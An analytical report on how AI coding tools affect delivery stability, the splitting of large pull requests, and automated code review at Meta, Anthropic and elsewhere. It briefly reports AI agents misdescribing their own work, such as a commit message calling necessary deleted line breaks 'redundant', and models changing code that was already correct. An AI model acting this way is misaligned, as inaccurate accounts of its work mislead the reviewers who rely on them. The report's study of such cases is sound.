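Code that needs few fixes can still cause outages after release. Google's DORA programme surveys developers about their software releases every year. In 2024 it estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, according to TechTarget. Stability measures how reliable a team's releases are, so the estimate doesn't mean 7.2% more outages.

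DORA suggested that larger batches were to blame, but this was a hypothesis about the cause, and the estimate itself doesn't test it.

The 2025 survey of about 5,000 people found that AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. RedMonk, an analyst firm, quotes DORA's estimate that if two people work in similar circumstances, the one who uses AI more will report less stable delivery but better code quality. Both reports could occur together if each change is better but the team releases many more of them, or if developers overrate the code they produce with AI.

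Google Cloud's summary of the 2025 report emphasizes volume, arguing that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. Larger batches are a separate explanation, since many small changes could also overload a team's tests. Most companies' pull requests have become both larger and more numerous, so a survey that links AI to instability can't show whether size or number matters more.

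*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, attributes much worse figures for 2026 to DORA's report on the return on investment in AI. Incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%, while the change failure rate (the share of deployments that cause a failure) rose from 5% to 6% in DORA's model.

The 242% figure is a poor guide to how much riskier a typical pull request has become. If these numbers were simple totals for the same teams, a 1.6-fold rise in monthly incidents and a 3.42-fold rise (242%) in incidents per pull request would mean that the number of pull requests fell by 53%, but nearly every study finds that it rose. The 242% may instead be an average of each team's own ratio, which a few teams with very few incidents at the start could push up enormously. The change failure rate, which the post describes as part of a model, rose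 by only a fifth.

### Industry data

In *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, Faros describes its 2026 measures of quality and stability as considerably worse than a year earlier. Its headline figure for bugs is a 54% increase per developer when AI use was high. But developers also finished 66.2% more epics (large planned pieces of work), so the number of bugs per epic fell by about 7%. That drop is reassuring only if epics stayed the same size.

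Chen and Stratton, whose design is stronger, found no significant change in bug reports per developer. But those reports don't include every incident, so AI could still have made outages more frequent.

### The Amazon outages

The most widely reported incidents linked to AI coding tools happened at Amazon, which disputes most of the connection. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, its cloud business. Amazon replied that there had been only one, in December 2025, and that it had affected a single service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened without AI. It then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

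*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week in March, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the *Financial Times* report, quotes an internal briefing note describing a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with characteristics that included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to the *Financial Times*, someone removed the reference to AI from the note before engineers met to discuss it.

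Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

According to the headline, senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. CNBC, cited by Roytburg, reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff to expect "controlled friction" when deploying changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon has confirmed only one new review rule, which covers production access and was introduced after the December incident.

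None of these accounts mentions the size of a pull request, so the outages aren't evidence that large AI-written changes are dangerous. They are better evidence of how widely one error can spread. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let one team's error have "broader impact than it should have". In the wiki case, AI contributed to an outage without writing any code, and a study of AI-written pull requests would miss such cases.

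### Size or authorship?

If AI-written pull requests do fail more often, the cause could be the code itself, the size of the changes, or both. None of these studies measures how size and authorship together affect reverts or incidents. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, since it accounted for size when comparing follow-up fixes.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied only agents' pull requests. They found that among pull requests in the same repository that touched the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. This suggests that difficulty finishing a change is a warning sign independent of the change's size, but it doesn't show how the same change would have fared if a person had written it.

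The example below shows how size alone can make AI look riskier. All the figures are illustrative.

| Author | Small pull requests | Large pull requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% of the total, 2% fail | 20% of the total, 6% fail | 2.8% |
| AI | 50% of the total, 2% fail | 50% of the total, 6% fail | 4.0% |

AI-written pull requests fail 43% more often than people's overall, but at the same rate when small ones are compared with small ones and large with large. Whether to adjust for size depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to adopt AI needs the overall rates, because if AI makes changes larger, the extra failures are a result of adopting it. A company that already uses AI and is considering a size limit needs to know how the failure rate would change if developers submitted the same work in smaller pieces.

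An experiment could answer both questions. A company would randomly assign each of a few thousand similar tasks to a developer working with or without AI. It would also decide at random whether the developer submits the work as one pull request or several. Comparing the four resulting groups would also show whether size matters more when AI writes the code. Reviewers and release procedures would have to be the same for all four.

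Researchers would need to count failures per task, because a task split into five pull requests has five chances to fail. They would also need to count every kind of repair, including reverts, rollbacks, disabled feature flags and later fixes, and follow the code for months. The people judging whether a task caused an incident shouldn't know which group the task was in.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 3% of tasks, it would need about 3,800 tasks with AI and 3,800 without. Serious outages are much rarer. If they followed 0.1% of tasks without AI and 0.15% with it, the experiment would need about 78,000 tasks in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

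## Can large changes be split before review?

Developers can split most large changes before review, and coding agents can now do much of the splitting. It is less certain that reviewers then catch more bugs, and when pieces depend on one another, a delay in one can delay the others.

### Where to cut

Large changes are easiest to split when they combine unrelated tasks. If an agent adds a payment option and also tidies the code that sends receipts, the developer can submit two pull requests and merge them in either order. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejecting them. People do this too. *Atomizer* (2026) cites estimates that 11% to 40% of commits mix unrelated work.

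A developer can also split a single task, for example by submitting the refactoring first and the new behavior afterwards, so that the first reviewer only has to check that the existing behavior has not changed. Splitting by service lets each team review the code it owns. Splitting by layer separates the database from the server code and the web pages, but a reviewer may then have to approve a database column before seeing any code that uses it. A team can avoid this by building a limited version of the whole feature first, for one product or one country, and extending it later.

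### A 40-file change in five pull requests

Suppose the online shop, which keeps all its code in one repository, wants to accept euros as well as pounds. An agent builds the feature on one branch and changes 40 files. The developer then has the agent divide the work into a stack of branches, each starting from the one before.

| Pull request | Files | Change | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
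| 1. Formatting | 16 | Replace many copies of the price-formatting code with one shared function | Prices look exactly as they did |
| 2. Storage | 5 | Define how the shop records a currency, and add a column for it to the order database | Existing orders count as pounds |
| 3. Payments | 6 | Accept a currency with each request, and treat a missing one as pounds | Requests from the old checkout still work |
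| 4. Checkout | 8 | Save the customer's currency and send it to payments, behind a feature flag | The amount and the currency always match |
| 5. Website | 5 | Let customers choose euros, behind the same flag | The choice reaches the checkout |

The shop still works after each merge. The formatting pull request touches the most files but is probably the quickest to review, because nearly every edit is the same.

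Suppose the formatting change merges, and then the reviewer of the storage change asks for currencies to be recorded as three-letter codes such as "EUR" instead of symbols, because several countries use "$". The developer corrects the storage branch, but the payments, checkout and website branches still contain its old version. The developer has to rebase them in order, replaying each branch's commits on top of the corrected branch below. Even if this causes no conflicts, the developer still has to fix the checkout, which sends "€". The automated tests then run again on all four open pull requests.

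Any earlier approval of the payments change was for code that has since changed. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, explains that GitHub records which revision an approval covers and can dismiss the approval when the code changes, but only where branch protection applies. It did not apply to one of the startup's stacks.

### Tools for stacks

Developers used to do this rebasing by hand. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer named West, who describes five steps to repeat whenever a reviewer asks for a change near the bottom of a stack. West puts the practical limit at three or four pull requests, because beyond that the effort of tracking dependencies outweighs the benefit to reviewers. The shop's stack already exceeds that limit.

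GitHub now automates much of the work of stacking pull requests. *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (GitHub, July 2026) describes a map of the stack on each pull request's page and a "skill", a set of reusable instructions that lets coding agents create stacks. When someone merges the lower part of a stack, GitHub rebases the rest, and users can also rebase a whole stack with one click. Every pull request in a stack has to meet the main branch's rules, whichever branch it targets. The announcement quotes TED's chief technology officer, who turned to stacks because AI had made pull requests too large for reviewers, but it includes no measurements.

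A team can also merge a whole stack with one click. This is convenient, but deploying all five changes together loses the advantage of releasing them separately.

The tool is of little use to most outside contributors to open-source projects. They usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and GitHub's documentation says that all the branches in a stack must be in the same repository.

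### Agents that divide their own work

A developer can tell an agent to work in small steps from the start, or let it finish and then have it reorganize the result. The second approach has been easier to study because researchers can give several tools the same finished change.

Large changes are hard to split mainly because some edits must land together. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a program keeps a list of storage systems and a separate setting for the default one. One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list, and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". If either edit lands alone, the default isn't in the list and the program crashes when it starts, so both edits belong in one commit.

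Jiang and colleagues built a tool, RucTangle, that checks for this:

1. An agent groups the edits by purpose and proposes an order.
2. The tool applies the commits one at a time and checks after each that the project's tests will load.
3. If they won't, it tries a different order, then asks the agent to regroup the edits, up to twice.
4. If that fails too, it joins neighboring commits until the tests load.

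Researchers tested RucTangle on 131 changes written by a Claude agent, with a median of seven files and 350 added lines. It split the changes into a median of eight commits each, and the code ran after every commit. This took an average of about four and a half minutes per change. Making one commit per file left 27.5% of the changes with at least one version that wouldn't run. Two other tools that use language models failed in 20.6% and 26.2% of cases, although the researchers had to adapt one of them, *Atomizer*, for Python.

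This is a weak standard, because code that loads its tests can still fail them. But the commits also seldom broke working tests temporarily. On average, 1.7% of the tests that passed at the end had stopped passing at an earlier commit, compared with at least 16.4% for the other methods.

It is harder to judge whether an agent has grouped the edits sensibly. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) took 800 real changes that developers had made in several commits, combined each change's commits into one, and asked agents to recover the originals. Nearly all the agents' commits could be applied in order, but the quality of the grouping varied widely. Agents tended to put all the edits to a file in one commit and to put supporting edits in the wrong commit. The developers' grouping isn't the only reasonable one, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad split. *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015) tested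 an older tool at Microsoft more directly, by having 20 developers judge how it had divided their own changes. Sixteen of them called the division correct and complete.

Having an agent split a large change may also help other agents repair bugs. Jiang and colleagues gave agents 453 changes that had broken existing tests. When each change came as a single block, one model repaired 26.9% and another 30.8%. When the agents received the change split into commits by RucTangle, along with the result of a search for the faulty commit, the same models repaired 31.3% and 36.0%. Of four more models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the commits and how much from the search.

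An agent's explanation of its commits can also mislead. In one case, a faulty commit deleted necessary line breaks, and its message described them as "redundant". A repair agent found the deletion and repeatedly proposed undoing it, but kept returning to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything. Such a message could mislead a human reviewer too, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether splitting the changes helps people.

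### Do people review divided changes better?

The most relevant experiment with people found little benefit from splitting changes. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed two changes to a simple arcade game, one that gave an enemy new behavior and one that was a refactoring. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request and half received them in two. The researchers had planted three bugs.

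| Result for 14 reviewers in each group | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. It depends on just seven comments, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance result that this creates. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a real improvement in finding bugs.

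The whole change was only about 100 lines in seven files, small enough to be one pull request under Google's guidance. So the experiment tested the harm of mixing two purposes, not of length. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues cite, had more encouraging results. Students who saw mixed changes separated by purpose did better on review tasks in about the same time.

The case for splitting a 2,000-line change still relies mostly on indirect evidence, such as Fregnan and colleagues' finding that reviewers missed more bugs in the last file than in the first. Splitting would reduce those misses only if the reviewer were fresh for each piece. Someone who reads five pull requests in one sitting may be just as tired by the end as someone who reads a single large one.

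### Google's large-scale changes

Google splits its largest changes because making them in one step is impractical. According to Google's book, the largest change that engineers can make at once shrinks as the codebase and the number of engineers grow, because it becomes difficult to run every affected test and to make sure that nobody has edited the files in the meantime.

*Chapter 22 Flashcards*, a set of study notes on the same chapter, describes the process. An engineer first writes a proposal, and a committee decides whether to authorize changes to files that other teams own. Automated tools then make the edits, and the engineer divides the result into parts called shards. A program called Rosie sends each shard to suitable reviewers, tracks approvals, handles conflicts and submits the shard.

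This works best when the shards don't depend on each other. To rename a function used in 5,000 files, engineers can add the new name, keep the old one working, and move the files over in any order. If one team takes a month to approve its shard, the others can still merge theirs. The five parts of the shop's euro feature have to merge in order, so a delay to one holds up every part after it.

### Pieces that block one another

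In Google Cloud's *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes an attempt to split a large change that went badly. Boonstra had spent days on a new feature for an AI agent, including a rewritten dashboard, and the pull request was too big for any one reviewer to grasp. The team tried to split it, but the first piece couldn't merge without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. A simple fourth piece had already been approved. Other developers were changing the same files, so conflicts multiplied. By the end of the week, the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole.

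Part of the problem was where the team split the change. The bottom pull request in a sound stack can always merge alone, but Boonstra's couldn't. Even a well-ordered stack can be slow, though. Suppose each of the shop's five pull requests has an independent 80% chance of approval on the first day. If they were unrelated, each would have an 80% chance of merging that day. In a stack, the top one can merge only if all five are approved, which has a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

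Boonstra's team now lets reviewers approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which avoids 12-hour waits between time zones.

Records from open-source projects also link stacks to delay. Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*, studied 29,580 stacks from 15 projects that use the review tool Gerrit. Most had only two or three changes. A change in a stack took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as a single change of similar size, and changes in the middle of a stack generally took longest. A third of the changes in stacks came to depend on a different change, or on none, before they merged. Repeated testing added to the work. In the OpenStack projects, which test strictly, a change in a stack received a median of 10 to 14 automated test reports, compared with fewer than two for a single change.

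The 2.6 figure compares one part of a stack with a single change of the same size. A developer deciding whether to split a 2,000-line change needs to know whether five 400-line parts would take longer to review than the original, and the figure doesn't show that. Developers may also use stacks for harder work, which could explain some of the delay. Stacked changes weren't always slower to review. In Wikimedia's projects, reviews of changes with fewer than ten lines took a median of 12 minutes in a stack and 95 minutes alone. For changes of 100 to 999 lines, the medians were 66 hours in a stack and about four hours alone. These results are at least consistent with the idea that the parts of a stack should be very small.

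### What a cut can hide

Splitting also hides connections between files. The shop's 40 files make 780 pairs, and only 183 of those pairs are in the same pull request after the split. This helps if the files in the other 597 pairs are unrelated. But if the checkout rounds euro amounts up and the payments service, in a different pull request, rounds them down, a reviewer who sees only one of the two can't find the fault. One person should read the whole stack, at least quickly.

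A fixed size limit can make this worse, because a developer or an agent can satisfy it by cutting anywhere. A ten-file limit would force the shop to split its formatting change, even though the 16 near-identical files are easier to check together. It would also allow an eight-file pull request that mixed three unrelated jobs. When Jiang and colleagues split changes without regard to meaning, making each block of changed lines a separate commit, 37.4% of the changes had at least one version that wouldn't run.

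### Rules for authors

Some teams limit what authors may submit, and others ask them to prepare their changes better. Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column below divides the "helped most" figure by the "used or seen" figure, because developers could choose only strategies they knew.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Approximate share of those who knew it |
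|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work first | 41% | 27% | 65% |
| Authors explain their intent | 36% | 26% | 70% |
| Authors finish the work before asking for review | 41% | 15% | 35% |
| Block pull requests over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 60% |

Few people had tried size limits, which is mostly why they look unpopular in the third column. Those who had tried them were almost as likely to favor them as self-review. The comparison is rough because someone who knew only two strategies could pick both. Newman and colleagues also caution that a strategy people call helpful may not improve reviews.

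Self-review can also lead to a split, because an author who reads all 40 files may notice that they do several jobs. This takes the author's time instead of the reviewer's. The respondents' self-review could include a check by an AI tool, so the figure doesn't show how many authors read their own code.

A written plan lets the team discuss a change even earlier. One engineering manager in the study asks the team to write a document explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep it with the change. If the shop's developer had written one, a colleague could have objected to currency symbols before any of the 40 files existed.

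If a large agent pull request has no plan, GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a breakdown, or at least a summary of each part, before commenting on the code. It suggests requesting a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files or if the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. These tests are better than a line count because a long mechanical change can pass them while a short, muddled one fails, but a person has to apply them.

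### Apache DataFusion's limits

Open-source projects can't rely on authors to prepare their work, because anyone can submit a pull request. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, which builds software for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to agents, with little or no human checking.

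The project made four changes:

- Contributors who can't merge code themselves may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers close pull requests much sooner if the author ignores comments or pastes in an agent's replies.
- Tests run in the contributor's own fork. On some days, jobs on the project's shared account had waited more than seven hours to start, and the wait is now minutes.

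The limit of three discourages splitting, because an outside contributor with the shop's five-part stack would have to keep two parts as drafts. In the batch-size model, the limit acts like a higher fixed cost per pull request, which favors larger ones. DataFusion's main problem was the number of careless submissions, so the limit may be worthwhile even though it discourages splitting. The number of open pull requests was still rising when Lamb wrote in December.

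Lamb also requests changes far more often than before, which has made some pull requests much smaller without splitting them. One had more than 1,200 changed lines of code and tests that made its effect hard to verify. After several rounds of revision, the project merged a 191-line version that showed the change in behavior clearly. Splitting the original into six parts would still have left reviewers with all 1,200 lines to read.

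## Which parts of review can be given to machines?

Teams now use AI to help people understand a change, to look for faults, and to decide whether a person needs to review it. AI reviewers find real faults, but no study shows that they can replace a careful person on a large change. Meta, which has published the most detail, automates review mainly for low-risk changes and leaves the rest to people.

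### Helping a person read

Salesforce built a tool called Prizm after its pull requests began regularly exceeding 20 files and 1,000 lines. Prizm groups the edits by purpose instead of showing the files one after another. It divides the change into pieces without splitting any function, sorts the pieces into broad groups, then joins groups that depend on one another, share files or serve the same goal. At the online shop, Prizm would show the code that writes the cart's message beside the discount service's code that reads it.

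Prizm also looks up the task behind the change, earlier pull requests and past defects, and it explains each warning so that the reviewer can check the reasoning. The analysis takes up to five minutes for a large pull request, so it starts in the background as soon as the author opens the pull request.

Salesforce gives no figures on whether reviewers now find more faults. The approach is promising because it deals with connections between files and avoids the delays of a stack. But the team still merges one large change, so grouping does not make the change easier to undo.

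Many developers get similar help from general-purpose AI tools. When Newman and colleagues asked developers how they used AI in review, 79% said they used it to understand pull requests, and 25% said they used it to decide which parts to focus on. Interviewees used AI to understand a pull request more often when it was large or the code was unfamiliar.

A reviewer who relies on a summary can repeat its mistakes. If the shop's header change appeared in the summary as a simple rename, the reviewer would have little reason to check who can issue refunds. In the same survey, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they had not reviewed code sufficiently themselves after relying on AI. Developers had found helpful remedies for the other main problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but not for this one.

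### Do AI reviewers find faults?

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI review, found faster decisions but no improvement in quality. It covered 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects, from before each project used AI reviewers until after it adopted agents. The time from opening to decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in projects that moved quickly to agents. Projects that had relied heavily on an earlier generation of AI reviewers showed no significant change.

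Dividing decision time by lines changed makes large pull requests look fast. If a team takes two days to decide on any pull request, a 500-line one takes four days per thousand lines and a 1,000-line one takes two. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so some of the apparent gain in speed may come from the size of the changes.

The study's measure of quality also doesn't show whether reviewers caught bugs. The study counted warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed and in 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers. Most of the difference came from the repeated-reviewer sign, which appears automatically when a single AI tool reviews everything. The study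 does show that AI review didn't make oversized changes rarer.

Merge rate is an even less direct measure. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that 45.2% of 281 pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers merged, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 with comments only from people. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to irrelevant comments. But maintainers may have ignored some of these pull requests because they didn't want the feature, and a good reviewer should sometimes prevent a merge. An earlier analysis cited in the paper is more informative about the comments themselves. It found that pull request authors acted on 60% of people's comments and on 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI tools.

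Jellyfish reports a much better result from its own staff. It turned on Bugbot, an AI reviewer, for 18 engineers and compared their work in two consecutive periods of 43 working days in 2025. Pull requests per engineer rose from 11.4 to 23.9, bugs per engineer fell from 2.7 to 2.2, and the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. But the engineers had only about 49 bugs before and 40 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of pull requests that drew a request for changes rose slightly, from about 10 to 13, because the engineers opened twice as many.

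Jellyfish also says the average pull request shrank by 82%, from 1,481 lines to 268. The same two numbers appear in a comparison it made months later between the 18 Bugbot users and 54 colleagues who didn't use the tool. The 82% is therefore probably a gap between two groups rather than a drop over time. If it were a drop, the engineers would have doubled their pull requests while writing 62% fewer lines. In the later comparison, the users' pull requests also took longer to complete, with a median of 17.8 hours against 5.5. Jellyfish thinks this was because they were competing for the same human reviewers.

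Developers generally believe that AI improves their reviewing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. AI may have kept that load from getting worse, but it evidently didn't remove it.

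A more direct test is to run an AI reviewer on changes known to have caused problems. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human review had missed these bugs, so the checks would be a useful addition to it, but they would still have missed about two-thirds. The estimate may be too high, because the review agents can look up information about past incidents.

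### When the same model writes and reviews

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose a model misses 20% of bugs each time it reviews a change. If the misses were random, five reviews would miss 0.03% (0.2⁵). But if three-quarters of the missed bugs are of a kind the model never detects, even fifty reviews would miss at least 15% of all bugs.

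Clinton argues that agents with separate, narrow tasks "do not share biases and blindspots". A fresh agent doesn't start from the author's reasoning, but it can't supply knowledge the underlying model lacks. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the blogger paddo objects that every reviewer in the process Anthropic has published for its Claude Code team is a Claude model. When paddo compared models' coding ability, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed both tests every time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol repeated a different mistake.

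paddo also has models from other companies review changes after Claude has reviewed them. Over about five weeks, 29 of 51 such reviews found a serious bug, including a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

These logs show that one review by Claude wasn't enough, but not that the next review had to come from another company's model. A second review by Claude might have caught some of the same bugs, but paddo didn't test this. One large pull request also accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude judged which findings were real, so it could have dismissed a genuine bug it couldn't recognise.

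Extra reviews can also create work, since a model asked to find problems tends to find some. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Claude models often changed code that was already correct. According to paddo, one of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change.

### How Meta's RADAR chooses changes

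Developers already decide informally which AI-written changes to check. In open-source projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests got no human review, compared with 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. Leaving test changes unreviewed is questionable, because a weakened test can let faults through later.

Meta's RADAR makes the choice with explicit rules. As Adams and colleagues describe it, a diff goes through six stages, and a failure at any of them sends it to a human reviewer:

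1. Eligibility: RADAR checks who or what wrote the diff. Meta's main refactoring agent has to follow an approved runbook, which is a stored prompt for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents and few reverts, and people must have rejected few of its diffs. A human author needs a suitable role and a team on call to deal with problems.
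2. Rules: RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and anything that needs an additional reviewer.
3. Risk score: A machine-learning model ranks diffs by how likely they are to cause an incident, and only those below a set risk level continue.
4. AI review: A language model reads the code. It approves the diff only if every change fits a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
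5. Validation: Conventional automated checks have to pass.
6. Landing: An agent's diff lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can land a diff immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards unless it also passes a stricter check.

The limits depend on the source of the diff.

| Source | Risk score required | AI review of each diff |
|---|---|---|
| A script that always makes the same edit | None | No, people approve the script instead |
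| An agent with a trusted runbook | Among the safest 50% | Yes |
| Other AI sources | Among the safest 20% | Yes |
| A person | Among the safest 5% | Yes |

Each part of Meta can change these limits, and one effectively ignores the risk score for automated diffs and relies on AI review.

The shop's header change might get through such a system, because it looks like a harmless renaming. The risk score might stop it if earlier changes to the gateway had caused incidents.

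### How safe are RADAR's diffs?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720. Its diffs were reverted at a third of the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects diffs that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so the comparison doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do.

Meta's own description of the risk score suggests how large this selection effect could be. In its example, the riskiest 10% of diffs include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% include the remaining 40%, so a diff in the riskiest tenth is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the rest:

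(60 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 13.5

This gap would exist even if the same people reviewed every diff. RADAR has stricter limits and also applies rules and an AI review. Selection could therefore account for much of the fifty-fold difference.

The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because Meta calculates them from all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't land. If all the reverts and incidents came from diffs it did land, the rates for landed diffs would be 1.6 times as high, or about 54% of the other diffs' revert rate and 1/31 of their incident rate.

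Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random. To find out whether human review adds anything, Meta could have people also review a random share of the diffs that RADAR approves, then compare later reverts and incidents with those from the other approved diffs. Experts examined the incidents by hand, and a brief footnote seems to mean that human reviewers would have caught none of them. This is relevant evidence, but it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

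Meta also loosened one risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, after which RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. The paper doesn't give the earlier approval rate. It also doesn't give revert and incident rates separately for before and after the change, so it can't show how much risk the looser limit added.

The claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%" can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. It may mean that human-reviewed diffs took over 330% longer, in which case they took at least 4.3 times as long and RADAR's time was at least 77% shorter. The paper also reports that diffs spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare easier diffs with harder ones.

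### What automation leaves for people

Automating the easy reviews reduces the number of reviews people do much more than the amount of code they read. In the earlier example of ten diffs at Meta, eight had 20 lines each and two had 300 each. If RADAR reviewed all eight small ones, people would have 80% fewer diffs to review but only 21% fewer lines, and every diff left for them would be large.

RADAR approves some large mechanical changes, but its AI reviewer rejects diffs with substantial structural changes or a high estimated review effort. A 2,000-line feature would therefore normally go to a person. RADAR would help that person indirectly, by leaving them fewer small diffs to review.

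Automatic approval might also encourage authors to split their work. In the batch-size model, it lowers the fixed overhead of submitting a low-risk change separately. The shop's developer could get quick approval for the 16-file formatting change by separating it from the checkout code, which a person would still review. But an author could also divide a risky change into pieces that each look harmless, so a team would need to score related pieces together.

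Reviewers also learn about the system from small changes. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees was reluctant to automate review because it was the main way to follow what was happening in the product. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has had little effect on the spread of knowledge so far, because the diffs it handles differ from those people usually review. They warn that the effect could grow as RADAR handles more diffs.

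### Anthropic's process for Claude Code

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes how Anthropic combines AI review with human approval in proportion to risk. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude runs the tests before opening a pull request, and a second agent checks the change without having seen the first one's work. More agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate security review follows, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

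A classifier then determines whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals. According to paddo, changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval, including billing, the update installer and the configuration of the automated checks. After merging a change, the team puts it behind a feature flag, tries it with Anthropic's own staff and releases it gradually.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team aims to reduce manual review without increasing regressions or production incidents. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It tracks the number of human approvals and comments, and the time spent waiting for people.

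From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have had 20% more reverts. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show which part of the process helped, or whether the models wrote better code by September.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the approach because it offers customers a similar team of review agents (Anthropic, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that a newer service can fix and approve changes itself, though Anthropic warns that it may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

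### Should a person review every change?

StrongDM bans human review, which goes further than anything at Meta or Anthropic. Newman and colleagues report that OWASP and Debian require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a person to be responsible.

People who want to remove human review point out that it often fails. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites the software company Intercom, which approves more than 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. All of Intercom's past outages followed changes that a person had approved, but if people used to approve every change, that would be true however well review worked. Intercom also reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but it may have given AI the easier work.

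The company that He and colleagues studied provides better evidence. The share of its pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests. People still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes, so the evidence supports removing human review from some changes but not all.

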